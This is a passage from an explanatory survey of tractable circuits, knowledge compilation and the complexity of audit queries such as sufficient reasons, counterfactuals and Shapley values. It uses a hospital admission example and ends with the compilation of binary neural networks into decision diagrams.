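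Finding the most probable combination of fever and test result while summing out infection is a partial MAP query, which can be hard even on trees. A circuit can answer it if it is marginally deterministic for the queried variables, meaning that fixing only those variables leaves at most one non-zero input to each relevant sum. For the hospital, the designer can put fever and test result at the top of the circuit and infection at the bottom. The root then has four branches with weights 0.09, 0.17, 0.09 and 0.65, and the maximum, 0.65, is the correct answer.

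With 40 symptoms instead of two, such a root could have about 1.1 trillion branches. Rearranging the circuit for one set of variables can also make it unsuitable for another. Vergari and colleagues show that if every combination of values is possible, a circuit that is marginally deterministic for all sets of variables must treat the variables as independent. A designer therefore has to decide in advance which partial MAP queries matter.

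### Multiplying two circuits

Some questions involve a second function as well as the distribution of patients. Suppose the hospital considers admitting everyone who has a fever or a positive test. A circuit can represent this rule with the value 1 for patients it admits and 0 for the rest:

[F = 1] × (1 for either test result) + [F = 0] × [T = 1].

The share of patients admitted under the rule is the patient distribution times the rule, summed over all combinations of values. If a program can multiply the circuits for the distribution and the rule and keep the result smooth and decomposable, it can compute this share in one upward pass.

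When both nodes are sums, the program pairs every input of one with every input of the other. When both are products, it multiplies the parts that cover the same variables. The hospital circuit has two branches and the rule has two, so there are four pairs:

| | Fever | No fever, positive test |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.018 |
| Uninfected | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072 |

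These add up to 0.35, so the rule would admit 35% of patients. The joint table agrees, since the remaining 65% have neither sign.

The products were easy to match because both circuits can split the variables in the same way, first separating infection from the other two variables and then separating fever from the test. A vtree is a binary tree that records such a series of splits. A decomposable circuit is structured-decomposable if all its products follow one vtree.

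If two smooth circuits follow the same vtree, multiplying them creates at most one new node for each pair of old ones. *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference* (Vergari, Choi and colleagues, 2021) proves that this takes time at most proportional to the product of the two circuits' sizes, even if the circuits are not deterministic. The bound grows exponentially with repeated multiplication, reaching s^k when a circuit of size s is raised to the power k.

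Circuits that split their variables differently can be hard to multiply. Suppose one circuit contains a product of a node over fever and a node over test and infection, while the other contains a product of a node over test and a node over fever and infection. Grouping the four nodes by fever and test leaves infection in both groups, so the product of the two groups is not decomposable. Vergari and colleagues show that multiplication is #P-hard in general for circuits with different vtrees, even if both are deterministic.

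Some functions are simple enough to multiply with any smooth, decomposable circuit. These include weighted sums of decision trees and rules that test each variable separately, such as "fever and a positive test".

### Which structure makes which query tractable

The atlas breaks complicated queries down into operations such as multiplication, powers and logarithms, and works out what structure each operation needs. It leaves out MAP queries, which the earlier *Probabilistic Circuits* covers. The table below combines their results. A coNP-hard problem is at least as hard as checking that a formula has no solution, which most theorists also believe has no fast general method.

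| Query | Structure that makes it tractable | Difficulty in general without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal or conditional probability | Smooth, decomposable | #P-hard |
| MAP over all unobserved variables | Decomposable, deterministic | NP-hard without determinism |
| MAP over some variables, with others summed out | Smooth, decomposable, marginally deterministic for the queried variables | NP-hard, even for some deterministic circuits |
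| Entropy (the average uncertainty of a distribution) | Smooth, decomposable, deterministic | coNP-hard without determinism |
| Average value of one circuit under another | Both smooth, same vtree | #P-hard to build the product circuit |
| Total squared difference between two distributions | Both smooth, same vtree | #P-hard |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) | Both smooth and deterministic, same vtree | #P-hard without determinism |

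The middle column gives sufficient conditions. A particular circuit without the listed structure may still be easy to query, but there is no general guarantee.

Polynomial time can still be slow, since two circuits with a million edges each could have a product with a trillion. Vergari and colleagues tested their methods on deterministic, structured-decomposable circuits learned from 20 public data sets. The product of two circuits was usually only slightly larger than the larger one, because many pairs were always zero and could be dropped. Most calculations took less than a second. The slowest, a Kullback-Leibler divergence on a DNA data set, took 65 seconds and produced a circuit with more than three million edges. A program written for that query took 220 seconds on the same data, though it was up to ten times faster on smaller circuits.

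*A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (2024) extends this approach to other pairs of operations that behave like addition and multiplication. The resulting framework covers both partial MAP queries, which mix sums with maxima, and logical circuits, in which "or" replaces addition and "and" replaces multiplication.

### Logical circuits and the knowledge compilation map

Logical circuits came before many of these probabilistic models and have the same structural properties. Their inputs are statements that a variable is true or false. A decomposable logical circuit is in decomposable negation normal form (DNNF). If it is also deterministic, meaning that no two inputs of an "or" can be true together, it is a d-DNNF.

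Determinism prevents double counting. To count the patient types that the rule "fever or positive test" admits, a program can replace "or" with addition, "and" with multiplication, and each basic statement with 1. In smooth form, the rule is "fever with either test result, or a positive test with or without fever". This gives 2 + 2 = 4 instead of the correct 3, because it counts patients with both signs twice. Rewriting the rule as "fever with either test result, or no fever and a positive test" makes it deterministic, so that its two options never overlap, and gives 2 + 1 = 3.

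An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) is a more restricted circuit. It works like a flow chart that tests one variable at a time, always in the same order, although a path may skip variables. A free binary decision diagram (FBDD) also tests each variable at most once on any path, but different paths can use different orders.

Knowledge compilation translates a formula into one of these forms. The translation can be slow, but it happens only once, and many later queries are then fast. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis 2011, first published in 2002) compares the target forms by the queries they support and by their succinctness. One form is at least as succinct as another if every circuit in the second has an equivalent in the first that is at most polynomially larger. The table lists the forms from most to least succinct.

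| Form | Added restriction | Queries it newly makes tractable |
|---|---|---|
| DNNF | Decomposable | Whether any solution exists; whether the formula implies a given "or" of basic statements; listing all solutions |
| d-DNNF | Deterministic | Whether the formula is always true; how many solutions it has |
| FBDD | Tests one variable at a time | None known |
| OBDD | Same order on every path | Whether two formulas are equivalent |
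| OBDD with one order for all diagrams | Common order | Whether one formula implies another |

Some of the differences in succinctness depend on the standard complexity-theory assumption that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. Darwiche and Marquis recommend listing the queries an application needs and choosing the most succinct form that supports them. A hospital that only has to check that no admitted patient has a negative test can use a DNNF. If it also wants to count the types of patient admitted, it needs a d-DNNF. An FBDD would also answer both queries but could be much larger.

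They also consider operations that change a formula. Every form in the table supports fixing a variable's value. Joining two d-DNNFs with "and" is intractable unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. Two OBDDs with the same variable order can be joined efficiently with "and" or "or", and a single OBDD can be negated efficiently. An inspector who wants to combine a decision rule with separate constraints might therefore accept the larger diagrams.

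Sentential decision diagrams (SDDs), which Darwiche introduced in 2011, fall between OBDDs and d-DNNFs in generality. An SDD can branch on conditions about a group of variables, such as "exactly one of these two tests is positive", and a vtree determines the groups. Every OBDD corresponds to an SDD whose vtree separates one variable at a time, and every SDD is a d-DNNF. Adding weights to the branches gives a probabilistic SDD, which is a deterministic probabilistic circuit that follows a vtree.

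These forms are meant for computers, and Darwiche and Marquis note that the most powerful ones are unsuitable for people to write or interpret directly.

### Compiling a Bayesian network

Van den Broeck and Choi (2023) note in *Logic & Probabilistic Circuits* that for about 15 years, most interest in tractable logical circuits in AI and database research had come from their use in probabilistic inference. One way to turn an existing Bayesian network into a circuit is to record the steps of variable elimination. A program runs the elimination without fixing any evidence. It creates an input node for each value of each variable, such as [F = 1], and records each multiplication as a product node and each addition as a sum node. The entries of the network's tables become weights.

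For the original hospital network, eliminating fever and test result before infection gives the circuit drawn at the start of this section. For each infection status, the two fever entries form one fever node and the test entries form one test node. The final addition over infection forms the root.

The larger example, in which a nurse may call a doctor and the patient may get antibiotics, shows how a compiled circuit reuses its nodes. Eliminating infection first produces a table over fever and test result, and each of its four entries becomes a sum node. Eliminating fever then produces four more, over call and test result. Each of the first four nodes feeds into two of these, one where the nurse calls a doctor and one where the nurse doesn't, but the circuit stores it only once. Eliminating antibiotics, call and test result, in that order, adds four, two and one more, for 15 sum nodes in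 all. The call and the test result determine whether the patient gets antibiotics, so the four sums over antibiotics each have only one non-zero weight, and the program can remove them.

The result has all four structural properties:

- Each sum runs over the values of one variable, and a complete assignment selects only one of them, so the circuit is deterministic.
- Every branch of a sum covers the same eliminated variables, so it is smooth.
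- Each intermediate table enters only one elimination step, so no variable can reach a product by two routes, and the circuit is decomposable.
- The elimination order fixes how the products split the variables, so they can all follow one vtree.

The circuit has a few edges for each arithmetic step in elimination, so its size is also at most a small constant times n × d^(w+1), the bound on the number of steps. A network of 1,000 yes/no variables with treewidth 10 therefore compiles into a circuit with at most a few million edges. A single pass through the circuit then answers any marginal query.

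One can also encode the network as a weighted logical formula and compile the formula into a d-DNNF. The compiler has to separate parts of the formula that share variables, which Darwiche and Marquis do by splitting into cases by the values of the shared variables. For example, "(fever or positive test) and (fever or call)" is not decomposable, because both brackets mention fever. If the patient has a fever, the formula is true. If not, it reduces to "positive test and call". The compiled version is therefore "fever, or else no fever, a positive test and a call", which is decomposable and deterministic. When two parts share k yes/no variables, there can be 2^k cases, but the compiler can discard any case that contradicts the rest of the formula.

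### Small circuits for networks of large treewidth

Every network of small treewidth has a small circuit, but some networks of large treewidth have one too. A circuit for the 40 copies of one test result needs only a sum over two products, one with every field positive and one with every field negative, and has 82 edges. For the 40 diseases of which a patient can have at most one, a sum over 41 products is enough, and the circuit has 1,681 edges.

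For the copied results, a designer could also have avoided the problem by drawing a better graph, with the fields in a chain. A better graph is not always possible. Suppose a record has 39 independent fields, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a check bit that makes the total number of ones odd. Any 39 of the 40 values determine the remaining one, but fewer than 39 give no information about it. In any Bayesian network over these variables, the last variable in the ordering must therefore have the other 39 as parents, so the treewidth is 39.

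A circuit only needs to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. For each field after the first, it has one sum node for "odd so far" and one for "even so far". The "odd" node combines two cases: the new field is 1 and the earlier total was even, or the new field is 0 and the earlier total was odd. The whole circuit has fewer than 500 edges. Darwiche and Marquis use the same function on four variables as their first example of a logical circuit.

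The circuit's sum nodes act as extra hidden variables. Networks over only the original 40 variables have large treewidth, but adding a variable for the running total after each field would reduce it to 2.

Circuits can also represent dependencies that differ from case to case. Suppose the dependencies among symptoms form a tree in each of ten hospital wards, but the trees differ. A circuit can sum over the wards, with a small circuit for one ward's tree under each branch. A single Bayesian network over ward and symptoms has to include the links from all ten trees, which together may form a graph of large treewidth.

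When treewidth is large, the designer may have to try compiling the network to find out whether the circuit is small. Some distributions have no small circuit of the required kind.

### Learning circuits from data

A program can also learn a circuit without starting from a network. LearnSPN, which Robert Gens and Pedro Domingos introduced in 2013, works on a table with one row per patient and one column per variable. It looks for groups of columns that appear independent of one another and puts a product node over them. If it finds none, it divides the patients into clusters and puts a sum node over those, weighting each cluster by its share of the patients. It then repeats these steps on each group or cluster. The independence tests can be wrong, so the graph is only an estimate of how the variables depend on one another.

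Once the graph of a deterministic circuit is fixed, its best-fitting weights can be found by counting. If 100 of 1,000 patients in the records had an infection, the corresponding weight is 0.1. If the records do not show who had an infection, the patients in each branch cannot be counted directly. The program can instead use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating how likely each patient is to belong to each branch and recalculating the weights. The resulting weights may not be the best possible.

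Training changes the weights and input distributions but not the graph's smoothness or decomposability, so marginals remain exact for the learned model.

Large circuits were slow because their sparse graphs run poorly on graphics processors. Peharz recounts that RAT-SPNs, an early version designed for such hardware, were about 50 times slower than an ordinary neural network of comparable size. A later design, einsum networks, cut the gap to about five times by grouping many sums and products into single large operations. Peharz expects that specially written code could close the remaining gap.

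## Which audit questions are tractable for which models

An auditor may want to know why a system turned a particular patient away, what would have changed the outcome, or whether the system ever breaks a rule. In *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) compare families of classifiers by which of these questions a program can answer in polynomial time. They call the set of such questions a family's computational intelligibility. They apply the approach of the knowledge compilation map to Boolean classifiers, which take yes/no inputs and return a yes/no decision.

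### Nine queries about a classifier

The nine queries come from *On Tractable XAI Queries based on Compiled Representations* (Audemard, Koriche and Marquis, 2020). Explanation queries concern the decision about one patient, while verification queries concern the whole classifier.

| Query | Type | Example for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient reason | Explanation | Which of this patient's readings are enough to settle the decision? |
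| Counterfactuals | Explanation | What are the smallest changes to the readings that would reverse the decision? |
| Minimum-cardinality explanations | Explanation | How many of the patient's positive signs could become negative without changing the decision? |
| Counting | Verification | How many combinations of readings lead to admission? |
| Listing | Verification | Which combinations are they? |
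| Mandatory or forbidden features | Verification | Does every admitted patient have a positive test? |
| Irrelevant features | Verification | Does the fever reading ever affect the decision? |
| Monotone features | Verification | Could a fever ever turn an admission into a refusal? |
| Distance from a prototype | Verification | How different from a typical admitted patient can another admitted patient be? |

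Some of these queries can have exponentially many answers, so a listing query counts as tractable if the program can find each further answer in polynomial time.

Suppose the hospital always has both readings, so the component admits a patient exactly when they have a fever and a positive test. A sufficient reason is a set of readings that settles the decision whatever the other readings are, and it is minimal if removing any reading would leave the decision unsettled. For a patient with a fever and a negative test, the negative test is a minimal sufficient reason. For a patient with neither sign, the lack of fever and the negative test are each a minimal sufficient reason. For an admitted patient, the only minimal sufficient reason is both readings together.

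A counterfactual is an input that gets the opposite decision and differs from the patient's in as few readings as possible. The patient with a fever and a negative test needs only one change, from a negative test to a positive one, while the patient with neither sign needs two changes.

The rule is monotone in both readings, since changing either from 0 to 1 never turns an admission into a refusal. It admits one of the four possible inputs. This count weights every input equally, whereas the share of patients the component admits, 9%, depends on how common each input is.

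### Why decision trees pass and six other families fail

Audemard and colleagues prove that all nine queries are tractable for decision trees. They also prove that none is tractable for any of the following families, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution:

- DNF (disjunctive normal form) formulas, which list alternatives such as "fever and positive test, or fever and low blood pressure"
- decision lists, in which the first rule that applies settles the decision
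- random forests, which take a majority vote of many decision trees
- boosted trees, which take a weighted vote
- Boolean multilayer perceptrons, which are neural networks whose units output 0 or 1
- binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are mostly +1 or −1

Decision trees are easy to query because every input follows exactly one path to a leaf. If a classifier takes n binary readings and a path tests k of them, its leaf covers 2^(n−k) inputs, so a program can count admissions by adding up the totals for the leaves that admit. To find a counterfactual, it counts how many of the patient's readings would have to change to reach each leaf with the opposite decision. Swapping the labels on the leaves gives a tree for refusals, so questions about refused patients are just as easy.

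The hardness proof starts from formulas like the one in the first section, which join several brackets of "or" with "and". A random forest can represent any such formula with k brackets. It has one small tree per bracket, which votes to admit if the bracket is true, and k − 1 trees that always vote to refuse. Admission needs a majority of the 2k − 1 votes, so all k bracket trees have to vote to admit. A program that could quickly count the inputs this forest admits could therefore quickly tell whether the formula has a solution.

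For monotonicity, the proof adds a new variable x and uses the classifier "the formula is true and x is 0". If the formula has a solution, changing x from 0 to 1 turns an admission into a refusal. The classifier is therefore monotone in x only if the formula has no solution.

Every family in the comparison can represent any Boolean function. Audemard and colleagues point out that the classifiers people train usually come from narrower families, and they call for experiments on how hard the queries are in practice.

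### Finding one sufficient reason

Sufficient reasons are also easy to find for some models other than decision trees. In *Tractable Explanations for d-DNNF Classifiers*, Huang, Izza and colleagues (2022) prove that one minimal sufficient reason can be found in polynomial time if a classifier supports three fast operations: conditioning (fixing some of the variables), checking consistency (whether the classifier accepts any of the remaining inputs) and checking validity (whether it accepts all of them). d-DNNFs support all three, as do the more restricted SDDs and OBDDs.

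The algorithm starts with all the patient's readings fixed. It frees them one at a time, each time checking whether the readings that are still fixed determine the decision. For an admitted patient this is a validity check, and for a refused patient it checks that no remaining input leads to admission. If the decision is still determined, the reading stays free. Otherwise the algorithm fixes it again.

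For the patient with neither sign, the algorithm might free the fever reading first. The negative test still guarantees refusal, so the fever reading stays free. Freeing the test as well would allow an admission, so the algorithm keeps the negative test as the reason. If it had started with the test, it would have returned the lack of fever instead. Either answer is minimal, because once the decision is open, freeing more readings can't settle it. The algorithm needs one check per reading.

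A similar search finds a contrastive explanation, which is a minimal set of readings that could reverse the decision if they changed. Listing all the explanations is harder. The researchers' method calls a SAT solver, a program that searches for a solution to a logical formula, once for each explanation. SAT solvers are often fast but can take exponential time. *Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages* (2021), a longer version of the work, reports tests on 11 public data sets. Listing every explanation for an input took less than 0.2 seconds, though the circuits had only 14 to 484 nodes.

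### Shapley values

A sufficient reason identifies which readings settle a decision but does not score each one. SHAP, a popular method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, scores them using Shapley values from game theory. It starts with the model's average output, reveals the patient's readings one at a time, and records how much each changes the expected output. A reading's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders.

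If fever and test result were independent in the hospital, the component would admit 4.7% of patients. For an admitted patient, revealing the fever first raises the expected output from 0.047 to 0.18, the probability of a positive test. Revealing it after the test result raises the expected output from 0.26, the probability of a fever, to 1. The average of the two increases is 0.437. The same calculation for the test gives 0.517. The two values add up to the difference between the patient's output, 1, and the average output, 0.047.

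With 40 readings, there are about 1.1 trillion sets of readings that could already be known when a program reveals the next one. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, show that a program can avoid going through them all if the features are independent and the model's expected output is easy to compute. In the case of yes/no features, it needs the sum v_k of the expected outputs over all sets of k known readings, for each k from 0 to n. To find these sums, it changes the probability p of each of the patient's readings to (p + z)/(1 + z) and computes the model's expected output E_z under the new probabilities. These quantities satisfy

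v_0 + z v_1 + z² v_2 + … + z^n v_n = (1 + z)^n E_z.

Repeating this for n + 1 values of z gives n + 1 linear equations, which the program solves for the unknown sums. Conversely, subtracting the total of all the Shapley values from the model's output gives its expected output. Computing Shapley values and computing expected output are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors.

If the features are independent, Shapley values are tractable for linear regression, decision trees and tractable circuits. Marcelo Arenas and colleagues proved the result for deterministic, decomposable logical circuits at about the same time. Computing Shapley values exactly is #P-hard for logistic regression, even though many people consider that model interpretable.

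Fever and test result are not independent in the hospital, so the figures above rest on a false assumption. One alternative is to compute each expected output conditional on the readings already known. Another, marginal SHAP, draws the unknown readings from the whole population, regardless of the known ones. The three methods give the same admitted patient different values:

| Treatment of unknown readings | Fever | Test | Difficulty |
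|---|---|---|---|
| Features assumed independent | 0.437 | 0.517 | Same as computing the model's expected output |
| Conditional on known readings | 0.378 | 0.532 | Intractable even for trivial classifiers when features depend on one another as in the hospital |
| Drawn from the whole population | 0.415 | 0.495 | Polynomial for some models and distributions, including decision trees |

All three pairs are exact, so an auditor has to know which method produced them. The intractability result in the second row concerns naive Bayes distributions, in which all features are independent given one hidden cause. For example, fever and test are independent given infection. These networks have treewidth 1, and computing a single conditional probability is easy. The difficulty comes from the number of sets of known readings.

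Much of the recent progress concerns marginal SHAP. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) gives polynomial-time algorithms for several kinds of model when a hidden Markov model describes the inputs. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) extends this to tensor trains. A tensor network represents a large table as many small ones that share indices, and a tensor train arranges the small tables in a chain. Computing marginal SHAP is #P-hard for tensor networks in general, but it takes polynomial time if both the model and the input distribution are tensor trains. In that case, with enough parallel processors, the time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size.

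Decision trees, linear models and tree ensembles can all be converted efficiently into tensor trains. For an ensemble, this must refer to a numerical output, such as the sum of the trees' scores. If majority votes could also be converted efficiently, Shapley values under independence would give an efficient way to compute the share of inputs a random forest accepts, which is an NP-hard problem.

Marzouk and colleagues also apply the method to binarized neural networks. The problem is already hard with one hidden layer, so limiting the depth does not help, but limiting the width does. Converting a network to a tensor train takes time R^W times a polynomial, where W is the width and R is a bound on how many matching inputs a unit needs to switch on. If R is 10, R^W is 1,000 at width 3 and 10^30 at width 30.

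### Additive scores

Many hospitals would consider a points score transparent. Each finding earns a fixed number of points, and the hospital admits patients whose total reaches a threshold. In machine learning, this rule is called a perceptron, a neural network with no hidden layers. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares perceptrons with deeper neural networks and with free binary decision diagrams (FBDDs), which include decision trees.

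| Query | FBDDs | Perceptrons | Deeper networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Whether given readings are a sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Complete for a class believed to be harder than NP |
| Counting admitted inputs | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

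Some queries are easier for FBDDs and others for perceptrons. For a perceptron such as a points score, a program can find the smallest sufficient reason by ranking the patient's findings by how strongly they favour the decision, then fixing them in that order until the decision is settled. Counting the combinations of findings that lead to admission is hard because many different ones can reach the threshold.

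A generalized additive model replaces the fixed points with a separate curve for each input, such as one relating age to risk, and adds up the results. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) covers models whose curves are splines (smooth curves made of polynomial pieces), neural networks or boosted trees. If each input has only a few possible values, a program can evaluate the curves at every value and find both sufficient reasons and smallest changes in polynomial time. If the inputs are continuous and the curves are neural networks or boosted trees, even checking a proposed sufficient reason is coNP-hard.

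Some questions are hard even when each input has few values. For example, checking that a finding never affects the decision is coNP-complete. Suppose all points are whole numbers and a cough earns one point. The cough matters only if some combination of the other findings adds up to exactly one less than the threshold. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

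Shapley values are easy to compute for the total score, because each finding contributes to it separately. Computing them for the admission decision is #P-complete, because the effect of one finding depends on whether the others bring the total close to the threshold. Counting the inputs that lead to admission is equally hard.

Designers can avoid these two difficulties by using small whole numbers as weights. If 40 findings earn up to 10 points each, there are at most 401 possible totals. A program can go through the findings one by one and count the combinations that lead to each total. The hardness results rely on weights with many digits, so rounding the weights can make a score much easier to audit.

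### Questions that stay hard for decision trees

The greedy algorithm finds a minimal sufficient reason, which may not be the smallest. Suppose a tree admits anyone who has sign A, or both B and C. For a patient with all three, the algorithm might free A first and return "B and C", although A alone is enough. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard for decision trees. The minimum-cardinality explanations among the nine queries are easier to find because they set the remaining signs to 0, while a sufficient reason has to hold whatever values those signs take.

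An auditor might also accept a set of readings that, when fixed, gives the same decision with, say, 95% probability. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports that even a minimal reason of this kind is NP-hard to find for decision trees with independent features. The greedy algorithm fails because fixing another reading can make the decision less certain. If all four combinations of fever and test result are equally likely, the component refuses 75% of all patients but only 50% of those with a fever. For a refused patient with a fever, fixing the fever reading therefore lowers the probability of refusal from 75% to 50%.

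The problem becomes easier if the auditor asks which readings are enough on average over all patients. The average is the probability that two random patients who match on the fixed readings get the same decision. In the example, this probability is 62.5% with nothing fixed, 75% with fever fixed and 100% with both readings fixed. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that fixing another reading never lowers this average, so a greedy search finds a minimal set in polynomial time for decision trees with independent features.

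The same result holds for any model, including neural networks, if the distribution is a fixed list of records. The program can then compare the model's decisions on every pair of records, but the answer covers only the patients on the list.

Auditors may also want to write their own queries. FOIL, an earlier query language, lets them combine statements about inputs using "for all" and "there exists". *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) proves that some FOIL queries are far harder than NP even on decision trees, and that no FOIL query can define the smallest sufficient reason.

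In the query language EXPLAINER, queries can refer to the model only through two basic tests: whether it accepts every input that matches a partial description, and whether it rejects every such input. Both tests take polynomial time for decision trees and d-DNNFs. For these models, a program can evaluate any fixed EXPLAINER query with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver. The solver is necessary in general because some queries are NP-complete on decision trees.

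An audit can also become harder when the auditor wants to rule out unrealistic inputs, such as a newborn with 30 years of medical records. *Hard to Explain* (2024) considers using a neural network to decide which inputs are realistic. Explanation queries restricted to those inputs are then as hard to answer as they would be for a neural network, even if the classifier is a simple decision diagram.

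### Readable rules and huge trees

Computational intelligibility can disagree with what people find readable. A DNF formula with 20 short lines fails all nine queries, while a decision tree with a million leaves, which nobody could read, passes them all. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their similar measure is the right notion of interpretability. Both measures describe whether a program can efficiently answer an auditor's questions, and those answers are useful even when no person can follow the model's reasoning.

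The negative result for DNF formulas also leaves some audit questions tractable. Audemard and colleagues require each query to work for refusals as well as admissions, and their proof for DNF formulas depends on this. A program can easily check that every admitted patient has a positive test by looking for "positive test" in each line that does not contradict itself. It is hard to check that every refused patient has a negative test, because the formula does not list the refusals. Counting admissions exactly is also hard, but Bassan, Huang and Katz note that efficient randomised methods can approximate the count.

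A designer can make a DNF formula easier to audit by rewriting it so that no patient matches two lines, as in the previous section's version of "fever or positive test". The formula is then a d-DNNF, so a program can count its admissions and find sufficient reasons with the greedy algorithm, but the new formula may be much longer.

For example, suppose a hospital admits anyone with both signs of any one of 20 diseases, and no two diseases share a sign. The DNF formula has 20 lines. An equivalent formula in which no patient matches more than one line needs more than a million lines, and a decision tree needs more than a million leaves. The tree is so large because of the patients who have exactly one sign of each disease. There are 2^20 of them, about a million, and the hospital refuses them all. The tree can correctly refuse one of these patients only after checking the missing sign of every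 disease. No two of them are missing the same set of signs, so each needs a separate leaf.

This is why Darwiche and Marquis compare logical forms by size as well as by the queries they support. An OBDD can merge branches, so it needs only 40 tests for this rule. It checks the first sign of a disease, checks the second if the first is present, and goes on to the next disease if either is missing. A program can use this diagram to quickly calculate that the rule refuses 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, of the 1.1 trillion possible combinations of signs.

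## Translating a trained classifier into a checkable form

A designer who wants tractable audit queries can choose a tractable kind of model before training and accept whatever accuracy it reaches, or train a classifier first and compile it afterwards. To compile it, a program translates the trained classifier into a circuit that gives the same output for every input, and auditors then query the circuit. This restricts training less, but the circuit may be too large to build.

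In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) compile neural networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1. Each neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise (a step activation). The weights can be any real numbers, but each neuron's inputs and output are always 0 or 1, so it computes a Boolean function.

### From a neuron to a decision diagram

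Their example is a neuron with three inputs that outputs 1 when

1.15 A + 0.95 B − 1.05 C ≥ 0.52.

If C is 0, either A or B is enough to reach the threshold. If C is 1, A alone gives 0.10 and B alone gives −0.10, both too low, but A and B together give 1.05. The neuron therefore computes "A or B" when C is 0 and "A and B" when C is 1. A neuron with weights 1, 1 and −1 and a threshold of 1 computes the same function.

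The whole-number version is easy to turn into an OBDD. The program reads A, B and C in that order and keeps a running total. After A and B, the total is 0, 1 or 2. If it is 0, the output will be 0 whatever C is, and if it is 2, the output will be 1. The output depends on C only when the total is 1. Either A alone or B alone can produce that total, and both paths can share one node for C. The diagram has four nodes, while a full decision tree over three inputs has seven.

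The same method works for any neuron with whole-number weights, because only the running total affects the later steps. Let n be the number of inputs and W the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. The diagram needs at most about 2W nodes for each input, so its size and build time are at most proportional to nW.

With arbitrary real weights, every setting of the inputs so far may give a different total, but an algorithm that Chan and Darwiche published in 2003 still limits the diagram to about 2^(n/2) nodes. The first half of the inputs has only 2^(n/2) settings. After the halfway point, the remaining inputs can produce at most 2^(n/2) different sums, which means that many different totals lead to the same decisions. For 256 inputs, the bound is about 3 × 10^38 nodes, compared with about 5 million if the weights are whole numbers and W is 10,000.

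Compiling a neuron with arbitrary weights is NP-hard, so for large neurons Shi and colleagues round the weights to a fixed number of digits. They tested this on single neurons that take the 256 pixels of a small image as input and classify it as a handwritten 0 or 1. One digit of precision gave about 97.8% accuracy, and two digits gave 98.6%. Each extra digit makes the weights about ten times as large when they are scaled to integers, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. Rounding can change some of the neuron's decisions, so the audit applies to the system in use only if the designer deploys the rounded version.

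### From neurons to a whole network

To compile a network, the program first connects the neurons' circuits the way the neurons are connected. The combined circuit computes the right function, but it usually isn't tractable. Two neurons often take the same pixel as input, so an "and" of their outputs joins parts that share a variable, which makes the circuit non-decomposable.

The program therefore rebuilds it as an SDD. It starts with an SDD for each input and works upwards, combining the SDDs at each "and", "or" or "not". Each step is efficient on its own, but a long series of steps can take exponential time and memory, as with repeated multiplication of probabilistic circuits.

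Shi and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits from a standard data set, converted to black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. They trained small convolutional networks to tell two digits apart. The first layer is a 7 by 7 grid of neurons, each taking input from a 3 by 3 patch of pixels. The second is a 3 by 3 grid of neurons, each taking input from a 2 by 2 patch of the first layer, and all nine feed one output neuron. None of the 59 neurons has more than nine inputs, so the program could compile each one exactly, without rounding. The researchers trained the networks with smooth activations and replaced these with step functions before compiling.

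| Task | Test accuracy | SDD nodes | SDD edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 98.74% | 5,900 | 28,735 |
| 1 or 2, first network | 98.18% | 1,298 | 3,653 |
| 1 or 2, second network | 96.93% | 203 | 440 |

Shi and colleagues do not report how long compilation took. All three circuits are small enough that many queries run almost instantly, even though there are 2^256 possible images.

One query found that the smallest sufficient reason for correctly classifying an image as a 0 was three white pixels. If those three stay white, the network classifies the image as a 0 whatever the other 253 pixels are. The researchers then filled in the other pixels to look like a 1, and the network still classified the image as a 0. This behavior was not apparent from its accuracy of 98.74%. Another query showed that a block of pixels near the middle of the image has no effect on the network's output, because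 the output never depends on the only second-layer neuron that receives them as input.

### Two accurate networks with different robustness

The robustness of a decision is the smallest number of input variables that must be flipped to reverse it, which is also the number of changes in a counterfactual. Shi and colleagues prove that deciding whether robustness reaches a given number is coNP-complete for Boolean functions in general. The problem is hard even for DNF formulas. If a DNF formula accepts some input and no set of flips can reverse that decision, the formula accepts every input. With a fast test of robustness, we could therefore quickly check whether a DNF formula is always true, which is a coNP-complete problem.

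On an OBDD, answering the same question takes time linear in the size of the diagram. The program works up from the leaves and finds, for each node, the fewest flips needed to reach the opposite decision. Following the branch that matches the input requires no flips, and following the other branch requires one.

The three-input neuron outputs 1 when A and B are 1 and C is 0. From the node for C, reaching an output of 0 takes one flip. From the node for B on the path where A is 1, it takes two, because B must flip to reach the node for C and then C must flip. Flipping A first also takes two flips in total, so the robustness of this decision is 2.

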